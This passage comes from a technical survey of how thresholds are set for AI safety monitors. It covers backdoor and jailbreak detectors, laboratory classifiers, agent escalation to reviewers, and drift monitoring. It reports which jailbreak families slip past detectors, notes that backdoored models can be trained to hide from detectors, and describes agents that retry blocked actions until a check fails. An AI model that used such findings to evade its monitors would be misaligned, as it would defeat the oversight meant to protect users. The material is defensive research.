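The idea is that when two inputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes to the weights will worsen the model's output on both. Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors. One backdoor made the model hostile whenever the user's biography implied that they were a software engineer. The method separated these cases from normal ones with an AUROC of 98%, compared with 76% for the best of four detectors based on activations. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the method reached 100% and the best alternative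 reached 91%.

These language-model results are AUROCs, and Keenan and colleagues leave the threshold to the user, suggesting for example a 5% false-alarm rate on the trusted data. In their image tests they chose the threshold that gave the best test result, which an operator could not do. The method is also much slower than reading activations, so they propose it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged. More basically, the method detects unusual processing, which is not the same as harm. A backdoor is a separate mechanism trained into the model, whereas a jailbreak may simply get the model to apply its ordinary knowledge of chemistry to a dangerous question.

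Unlabelled data can sometimes be used to set a threshold with a target miss rate. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) covers AI systems that fake evidence of having done a task. It models the scores of apparent successes as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real successes and one for faked ones, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the faked curve passes as real. In two examples, the actual miss rates were 3.8% and 3.5%. Like other methods that use unlabelled data, this one fails when the cases it is meant to detect are rare. A further limitation, according to the paper, is that real data may form more than two clusters.

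### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what detectors catch at a fixed threshold. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, and 12 families of published jailbreaks. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals:

- *MTK* compares a prompt, at each layer of the model, with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. It flags a prompt if the mix of references closest to it differs from the mix around harmless prompts.
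- *GradSafe* compares the prompt's gradient with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- *HiddenDetect* measures internal activity associated with refusing.
- *A linear probe* learns to separate MTK's harmless references from its malicious ones.

The fifth, a baseline, uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a stretch of text is according to a language model.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured the rate on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. For the detector MTK, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Chance variation in the choice of 200 prompts would rarely push the rate above 9%. A threshold set on 200 real prompts produced fewer false alarms, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Some of MTK's harmless references also came from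 Dolly, so other Dolly prompts received especially low scores, which led to a low threshold.

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across the 12 families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3, because much of the earlier detection had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

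### How a high AUROC can hide a miss

Results for some attack families are much worse than the averages. One family wraps a request in a template and appends a string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK distinguished these attacks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 91.8%, but at the 5% threshold it caught only 0.2% of them.

The two figures are compatible because an attack can score higher than 92% of ordinary prompts and still fall below a threshold set above 95% of them. If all the attacks in a family have similar scores, a small change in the threshold can take the system from missing nearly all of them to catching nearly all of them.

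On Llama-2, for example, MTK caught 11% of the same family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The test used 500 ordinary prompts, so these rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms. Most of the attacks must have scored higher than between 92.4% and 94.6% of the ordinary prompts, which agrees with the measured AUROC of 94.2%.

The attacks in this family all contained the same request, which might explain why their scores were so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 new attacks from different requests. MTK still caught only 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, but when they removed the appended string, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. With the string, the prompts had fewer malicious references near them than harmless prompts did. Perplexity caught every attack in the original family on three of the four models because the string is improbable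 text, but it missed most of the fluently written attacks in other families.

Few services could accept blocking one harmless prompt in 20, so the table gives average detection rates for the 12 families with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on real prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
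| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

No internal detector averaged above 41.6%, although average AUROCs were as high as 96.2%. All the attacks came from published collections, so the attackers were not trying to evade these detectors. But not every miss does harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on.

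### Adding examples of a missed attack

The obvious remedy is to give the detector examples of the attacks it missed. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with prompts resembling the attacks that append a string. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They set a new 5% threshold each time.

| Model | Family caught, control | Family caught, targeted examples | Other families caught, control | Other families caught, targeted examples |
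|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The examples greatly improved detection of the attack family they came from on three models, but on two of those the detector caught fewer attacks from other families. On Mistral, the examples did not improve detection of their own family, and detection of the others fell sharply. MTK flags departures from the pattern around harmless prompts, and changing the references changes that pattern for every prompt. An operator who updates a detector after an attack should therefore retest it on all older attacks. Operators cannot add examples from a family that nobody has seen.

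Accidents in the reference data can also affect AUROC. Three badly formatted entries in the pool of malicious prompts happened to lie close to this family's attacks on Llama-2. Across 50 random draws of the references, AUROC for the family tended to be higher when the draw included more of these entries.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Real users' prompts are harder for a filter to classify than curated ones, and the hardest are legitimate requests about dangerous subjects. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes on 450 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. In a pair about malicious software, for instance, one person might want to analyse a program during an authorised investigation and the other to adapt it for an attack. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them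 by hand.

Schwarz built the probes from five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, the direction of harm was the difference between its average activations on 100 plainly harmful requests and on 100 everyday ones. A request's score was how far its activations lay in that direction. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of another 100 harmful requests would score above it. This fixes the detection rate on requests that stand in for the unavailable dangerous cases, whereas setting a threshold by budget fixes the false-alarm rate.

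On familiar kinds of data, the probes had AUROCs of at least 99.6%. They blocked no more than 1.2% of the 250 prompts in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous. On the main collection of 70 pairs, the same thresholds blocked 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of their harmless twins. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B blocked 69 of the 70 harmless twins. An operator who had checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms on these pairs.

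The scores did contain some information about the difference, since the harmful request scored higher than its harmless twin in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also varied by topic. Suppose the harmless and harmful requests about malware score 60 and 65, and those about poisons score 70 and 75. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, yet any threshold low enough to block the harmful malware request also blocks the harmless poisons request. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still between 23% and 33%.

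Probes fitted to the same training data in other ways had the opposite problem. They blocked at most 21% of the harmless twins but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. Changing the training data made a clear difference. On the three models that Schwarz tested this way, classifiers trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 98% or more on new pairs, and they still did well on two of the other collections. The activations therefore contain the information needed to tell harmful requests from their harmless twins, but a probe trained to tell plainly harmful requests from everyday ones doesn't learn to use it.

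Matched examples require someone to know in advance which topics will be dangerous. They also help only when the wording reveals the purpose. The two requests in each of Schwarz's pairs are for different things, but the owner of a locked phone and a thief can send the same words.

### How laboratories set their thresholds

Anthropic has mostly set thresholds by limiting false alarms. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the request and answer classifiers and chose the one that caught the most known jailbreaks within three limits. One limit was that the refusal rate on longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could rise by at most half a percentage point.

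*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a simpler rule for several of its classifiers, setting the threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. Two systems calibrated this way refused 0.038% and 0.073% of Anthropic's own traffic. Both rates were below the 0.1% target, unlike those from the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues carried over from Dolly. A likely reason for the difference is that WildChat consists of real conversations.

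The final system has two stages. A probe scores every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then refuses if a weighted average of both scores is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the first had flagged. The first stage's threshold has to be low, since any attack it misses never reaches the second stage. A low threshold is practical because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing.

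Nobody can measure the miss rate on future attacks, so Anthropic paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. An earlier two-stage version had passed the same test, but experts outside the programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

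On stored attacks, the probe did far better than the detectors in Tehabsim and colleagues' study. With its threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The miss rate may be higher, because an attack that the probe misses still fails if the model's answer contains nothing harmful. The probe also had an easier task, since it covered only questions about weapons of mass destruction, had a large training set written for that purpose, and could use the answer as well as the request.

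Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose thresholds by weighing the two errors. Their rule picks the threshold with the lowest value of

50 × (false-alarm rate on ordinary requests) + 5 × (miss rate on short attacks).

A one-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate therefore counts as much as a ten-point increase in the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers deliberately tested on different kinds of data from those they used to set the threshold. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

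| Test data | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity requests | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless cybersecurity conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| *Misses* | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
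| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly disguised by a language model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run as the language model. Its false-alarm rate was about ten times higher for people with legitimate cybersecurity questions than for everyone else, a milder form of what Schwarz found. It was also weakest against new disguises, the closest the test came to unseen cases. Combining the two reduced the overall error, although the margins of error were wide. The combined system used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the 8% or so of cases in between to the language model. Google has since deployed probes based on this research in Gemini.

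Where a miss could be catastrophic, a laboratory may block requests that are almost certainly harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and made it larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the system blocked almost all questions about biology at launch. A blocked question went to a weaker model, so the user usually still got an answer. By Chow's rule, this is a reason for a lower threshold, because deferring is worthwhile at a smaller risk when the user loses less by it.

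In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that describe permitted content and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this sent about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Getting the same reduction by moving the threshold alone would have let more of those requests through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar compromise for cybersecurity. The company chose a wider margin because the model was more capable. The safeguards gave fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but still triggered more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

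An average rate is a poor measure of how often safeguards interrupt people who work near the boundary. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, while SC Media quoted security researchers who said that the model refused to read a blog post or was blocked when asked to "write secure code". These reports can both be true, because if 2% of sessions concern security and the filter interrupts nine in ten of them, those interruptions add only 1.8 percentage points to the average.

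## Escalation by agents

An agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and each can set off a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, about 39% of 50-step tasks stop at least once if the steps are independent (1 − 0.99^50). To stop only 1% of such tasks, the operator needs a rate of about 0.02% per step. The example operator's 999 logged scores are too few for that rate, because the smallest conformal p-value they allow is 0.1%. The operator would need to log about 5,000 actions.

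Steps in a real task are rarely independent, so false alarms may cluster. At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, a fifty-step task produces half a false alarm on average, but the share of tasks stopped can range from 1%, if all the alarms fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. The operator can avoid estimating how much the alarms cluster by recording the highest score in each logged task and setting the threshold from those scores. With 99 logged tasks, a threshold at the highest recorded score stops at most 1% of new tasks on average, provided that the logged and new tasks are exchangeable. This threshold will be higher than one set on single actions at 1%, so the system will miss more dangerous actions.

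Long tasks can also make danger easier to catch. If a harmful plan takes five steps and the system has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches at least one of them 97% of the time. The extra chances only help when the harm comes late in the plan, but deleting a company's records can take a single step.

### Actions that change what comes next

Conformal guarantees assume that new inputs are exchangeable with the logged ones, and an agent's own actions can break that assumption. Suppose the operator recorded the log while a person approved every command. That person stopped the agent whenever it began to go wrong, so the log has few examples of what happens after an uncorrected mistake. An agent working alone can continue past a mistake, and one wrong edit to a configuration file may make every later input unlike anything in the log.

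Deferral changes the sequence too, because an agent that gets a "no" will try something else. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate two cases in *READY or Not*. If people review only finished work, the threshold doesn't affect what the agent did, so an operator can try many thresholds on the same saved runs. If people can step in during a task, each threshold leads to different runs, so the operator has to run or simulate the agent under each one. The whole-task method above falls between these cases. Logged tasks that ran without interruption correctly predict how many new tasks will stop, but not what happens after the first stop.

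Some actions also cannot be undone, whereas most theory of sequential learning assumes that an agent can make up for any mistake later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. On its own, the agent can only learn which is which by trying one, and it cannot reverse that choice, so it needs information from elsewhere, such as a person it can ask.

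### When models decide for themselves

Many agents have no separate score, and the language model itself decides whether to carry on or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the cut-off that each of eight models uses. Their cost model is Chow's rule, so the right cut-off depends on the costs of a mistake and of a review. The main tasks came from records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled.

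In each test, the model made a prediction in the first turn and chose in the second whether to implement it or escalate. The prompt included a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line. They took the accuracy at which the line crosses a 50% escalation rate as the model's implicit threshold.

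| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91%; mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92%; 3.3 70B: above 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100%; Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even when its prediction was certain to be right. Several of the curves rose and fell, so a single threshold summarizes them only roughly. The prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong, but an operator who doesn't know a model's default may incur unnecessary costs. If a mistake costs as much as four reviews, acting on a prediction that is 90% likely to be right costs 0.4 of a review on average. GPT-5-nano would usually escalate that case, which costs a full review.

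A model's size didn't predict its threshold, and neither did its family or self-confidence. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest estimate among the eight models, but still had one of the highest thresholds for acting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

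| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The paper's introduction says that stating the costs has no effect by itself. That is roughly true of Qwen, but GPT-5-mini gained 11.1 points.

Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers that read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time on every dataset, including one about films that it had not trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it the arithmetic but not how to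 estimate its own accuracy, which it would need to do for an unseen case because nobody can supply the hint.

### Asking when several options remain

Conformal prediction offers a rule that does not rely on the model's own judgement about when to ask. KnowNo, the method in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), brought it to robots that take instructions in plain language. In outline:

1. Collect past instructions together with the right option for each.
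2. Have a language model give every candidate option a probability. Choose a cut-off that the right option fails to reach in at most, say, 5% of cases.
3. For a new instruction, keep every option that reaches the cut-off.
4. Act if exactly one option remains. Otherwise, ask a person.

If a robot is told "bring me the cup", the model might give 60% to the blue cup, 30% to the red one and 10% to a glass. With a cut-off of 15%, both cups remain, so the robot asks the person which one to bring. If the data are exchangeable, the right option stays in the set at least 95% of the time. When it does, the robot either has no other option left or learns the right one from the person. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the chosen rates of task completion with 10% to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the person answers faithfully, and it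 does not account for errors in the robot's vision.

The right option may also be missing from the list. Suppose a robot has to warm soup in a metal bowl, and every option on its list puts the bowl in the microwave. If the model divides probability among only the listed options, the probabilities add up to 100% even though the right option is missing. One of the unsafe options can then get a high probability, and the robot goes ahead without asking for help. The classifier that had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog failed in the same way.

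A designer can add a "none of these" option, similar to the joker that stands for labels nobody has seen. This helps if the model gives that option enough probability when it applies. But the guarantee covers only the average failure rate over all instructions. With a 5% limit, the robot can fail every time the right action is missing from its options, as long as those cases are rare enough to keep its overall failure rate within 5%.

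Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, do without a list. They ask whether help would have materially improved what the agent did, and they limit the share of *those* cases in which the agent goes ahead alone. This is a true miss rate, which a large number of easy cases cannot dilute. The difficulty is that the agent only finds out whether help would have mattered when it asks. Their algorithm therefore asks at random as well:

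1. If the score is at or above the current threshold, ask for help.
2. If the score is below it, ask anyway with a small probability μ.
3. Whenever help turns out to have mattered, adjust the threshold. Lower it if the score was below the threshold, and raise it slightly if not. Make the downward steps larger when μ is small, to allow for the similar cases that went unnoticed.

The guarantee does not require exchangeability, so it suits an agent whose inputs keep changing. In tests on four tasks with three models, the algorithm's miss rate settled at the rate each model had when it decided for itself whether to ask for help. When the algorithm used scores learned from representations of the text, it asked for help less often than the model did in all 12 combinations of task and model.

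The guarantee tightens slowly when danger is rare. Asking for help on a random 1% of actions would use up the example operator's whole review budget. Even at that rate, the 95% confidence bound is still nearly 20 percentage points above the target after 100,000 cases in which help would have mattered. The example agent meets about one such case a day, so reaching 100,000 would take more than 270 years.

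### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that must avoid irreparable harm while it learns. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. It should end up nearly as safe as the mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

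In general, an agent can't stay nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 1,000 sections of equal width. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. The wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 0.025%. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that asks the mentor 100 questions has to guess in at least 900 sections. It picks the wrong action about 4,500 times, and its chance of causing a catastrophe is about 68%, while the mentor's is zero. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, the gap between its chance of catastrophe and the mentor's approaches 100% in the worst case as the number of steps, T, grows.

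Their positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The impossibility proof and the positive result both assume "local generalization", which means that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and x′,

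|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Doing in x what the mentor would do in x′ is therefore almost as safe as following the mentor in x, provided that the two are close. The algorithm relies on this directly:

1. Keep a set of candidate policies, with more weight on those that have matched the mentor's answers so far. Now and then, ask a question at random to update the weights.
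2. Draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor, asked because the situation was unfamiliar, chose that same action.
4. If it is further away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor and record the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The first two steps limit the number of mistakes, and the last two limit the harm from each one to L × ε. If the designer shrinks ε at the right rate, the product of these limits goes to zero as T grows, and the agent doesn't have to know L.

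How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the agent's chance of catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps with a question like T^(−1/(4n+2)). For a million steps, these expressions give:

| Features | Gap in the chance of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
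|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

The follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues covers environments in which actions change later situations and the agent can't start over. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in "Hell" early gets no credit for doing its best there. Under similar assumptions, the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to zero, but again very slowly when there are many features. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest a set of past examples could replace many of the questions.

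Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. Acting may cause unlimited harm, and abstaining teaches the agent nothing. They prove that an agent which always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar inputs, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm. If every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can safely learn whether acting would be worthwhile, so the agent has to keep abstaining.

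### Familiar actions with new consequences

The mentor results all depend on how distance between situations is measured. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues discuss an X-ray that shows a spot of 3 mm or 3.1 mm. Normally the two carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is good advice about the other. But if the risk of a fatal mistake from sending the patient home jumped from zero to 50% between these sizes, and distance were the difference in millimetres, L would have to be at least 5. A sharper jump would need a larger L, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to L. The researchers reply that a better description of the situation would place the two spots far apart.

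An agent can face the same problem even when it sees no difference between the safe and dangerous situations. Suppose a mentor has often approved the command to empty a folder called "exports", and a colleague then redirects that folder name to the live customer records. If the agent describes the situation only by the command and the folder name, the new situation is at distance zero from the old ones, and the agent deletes the records without asking, however small ε is. Local generalization is false for this description because two situations that share it call for different actions.

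Adding the folder's real location to the description would fix this case, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. Adding everything that might matter is also a problem, because the number of questions rises steeply with the number of features. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare their need for exact distances to a need for a perfect OOD detector, which remains an open problem. The mentor results therefore show how to get a safe policy from a good measure of unfamiliarity, which has to come from elsewhere.

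### What reviewers do with escalated cases

A deferral prevents harm only if the reviewer then makes the right decision. Chatrath and colleagues include this in their formula for the reliability of an agent and its reviewers together:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Here c is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, a is the share of those accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of escalated cases that are right after review. If h is lower than the agent's own accuracy on the escalated cases, escalation makes the system less accurate.

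The researchers applied the formula to 16 agent systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system escalated an audit when the agent's stated confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers set each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half, with a target reliability of 76%. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. To meet the target, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to review and GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2%, because GPT-5.4's stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were right.

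No clinician reviewed these cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. Agents were right less often than that even on the cases accepted without review, so no system's estimated reliability could exceed 90%. The lowest h at which each system would still qualify was 68% for Sonnet 5 but 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna, which sent 42% of cases to review. If reviewers were right only 70% of the time, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability would fall from 86% to 80%, and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 80% to 71%. A single value of h may also be too simple, because escalated cases tend to be the hard ones and escalating more cases can make reviewers less attentive.

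The share of unseen dangers that the system stops is the detection rate times the share of escalated dangers that reviewers recognise. If the threshold catches half of the dangers and reviewers approve 40% of those, the system stops only 30%. Reviewers may be less reliable on unseen dangers than on the familiar cases that an operator can use to test reviewers.

Reviewers may know things that an agent doesn't, which makes them worth asking but also makes it harder for the agent to know when to ask. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a rule for delegating cases must be able to identify where the person is the better judge. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of command. The reviewer is right 95% of the time when they know about a planned database migration and 55% of the time when they don't. If the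 two situations are equally common and the agent can't tell them apart, the reviewer's accuracy averages 75%, so the agent never asks. Asking only when the reviewer knew about the migration would have raised overall accuracy from 80% to 87.5%.

The timing of an escalation also matters. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when it runs into trouble. The agent's safety guarantee requires that mentors never cause the bad event, and the paper notes that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions. A reviewer who takes over halfway through a database migration may find that every remaining option loses data.

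An automated check can replace the human reviewer for most actions, as in Claude Code's auto mode. False alarms then take less of people's time, so the operator can set a lower threshold. But an agent that looks for another route after each block gives the check more chances to fail. Suppose the check misses 10% of dangerous actions, and an agent that has misunderstood its task tries five different ways of deleting the same files. If the misses are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one attempt gets through. Handing the task to a person after the second block reduces this to 19%. The operator can set that limit without examples of dangerous actions, by counting how often the check blocks an ordinary task twice.

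## Testing whether a threshold transfers

A threshold can work on the data used to set it and fail on other data. "The threshold transfers" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- *The false-alarm rate holds on new ordinary traffic.* The operator can test this directly, because ordinary traffic keeps arriving.
- *The detection rate holds on new dangerous cases.* The operator needs dangerous cases that had no influence on the system, and the result applies only to cases like them.
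- *Both rates hold after the model changes.* A new version or setting can change every score, so the operator has to repeat both tests.

These claims can fail separately. When Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors, thresholds set on real prompts kept false alarms down but missed most attacks from some families.

### False alarms on fresh traffic

To test the false-alarm rate, the operator keeps the threshold fixed, counts how many new ordinary actions the system defers, and compares that count with the range expected by chance. Suppose the example operator, whose threshold is the tenth-highest of 999 logged scores, collects 1,000 new actions. If the traffic has not changed, the expected count is 10, and the actual count will be between 3 and 20 about 96% of the time. If the operator treated the 1% rate as exact, the interval would be narrower, from 4 to 17, because it would leave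 out the chance variation in the original log.

A bigger sample measures the true false-alarm rate but does not remove that luck, since the rate for a log of this size can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. If the system defers 150 of 10,000 new ordinary actions, the false-alarm rate is about 1.5% and the reviewers have 50% more work than planned. The operator should then reset the threshold, even if the traffic has not changed.

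### Monitoring without inflating the error rate

Traffic can change at any time, so one test is not enough, but repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false warning. An operator who runs an independent test every day, each with a 5% chance of a false warning, has a 79% chance of at least one within 30 days. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that pooling the data does not solve this problem. In the paper's simulation, a standard confidence bound stayed within its 10% error limit when used once, but soon exceeded the limit when recalculated as data arrived.

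Their own method allows continuous monitoring:

1. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate before deployment, with a probability of at most δ₁ that the bound is too low.
2. After each new labelled observation, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. Make it wide enough that the probability of its *ever* exceeding the true average is at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

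The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most δ₁ + δ₂. The "error" can be any bounded loss, so the operator can use the method to monitor needless deferrals. This takes few extra labels because reviewers already examine everything the system defers.

The tolerance lets the monitor ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and monitored a classifier for a 10-point rise in its error rate. Of these distortions, only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although a person would probably notice that change least.

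One weakness of the method is that it reacts slowly to late changes, because it tracks an average over the whole deployment. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1% for 90 days and then jumps to 5%. If the tolerance is one percentage point, the average takes another 30 days to pass the 2% limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This reacts faster, but it no longer limits the chance that the tests ever raise a false alarm. It guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm from the tests is at least 1/δ observations, where δ is the error limit of each test.

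*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) lets the operator choose between these two kinds of limit. For a system that runs indefinitely, the average wait is usually more practical. At 10,000 actions a day, an average wait of at least a million actions means at least 100 days between false alarms, on average.

Conformal martingales work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on whether the next conformal p-value will be low or high. For example, a bet on low values could multiply the stake by 1.5 − p, which is 1.4 if p is 0.1 and 0.6 if p is 0.9. As long as the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the bets break even on average. The stake then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the monitor can raise an alarm if it does.

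*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends this to traffic that changes in harmless ways. Its monitor estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted, reweights the calibration data to match, and raises an alarm only if the reweighted data still do not fit the new observations. On three datasets in which the correct answers had changed, with the false-alarm probability limited to 1%, the monitor needed an average of 116 to 190 observations to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Both methods were given the correct answer for every observation, which an operator rarely has.

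The main theorem in the first four versions of the *WATCH* paper omitted the assumption that new data may depend on which observations came before but not on their order. The fifth version adds it and states that the practical results are unaffected. A bigger concern for an operator is that an attacker may have caused the shift, because a monitor that adapts to new kinds of input could start treating a steady stream of attacks as ordinary traffic.

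Labels are the main cost of monitoring errors among the actions that the system takes alone. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by combining a few human labels with many machine labels. Suppose a language model judges 3% of 10,000 answers to be wrong. People check another 200 and find 5% wrong, but the language model judges only 2% of those 200 to be wrong. The corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 2%) = 6%. This estimate is unbiased even if the machine labels are poor, and it is more precise if they are good. The method helps little with rare dangers, because 200 checked answers will almost never include one that the machine missed.

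### Detection on new families

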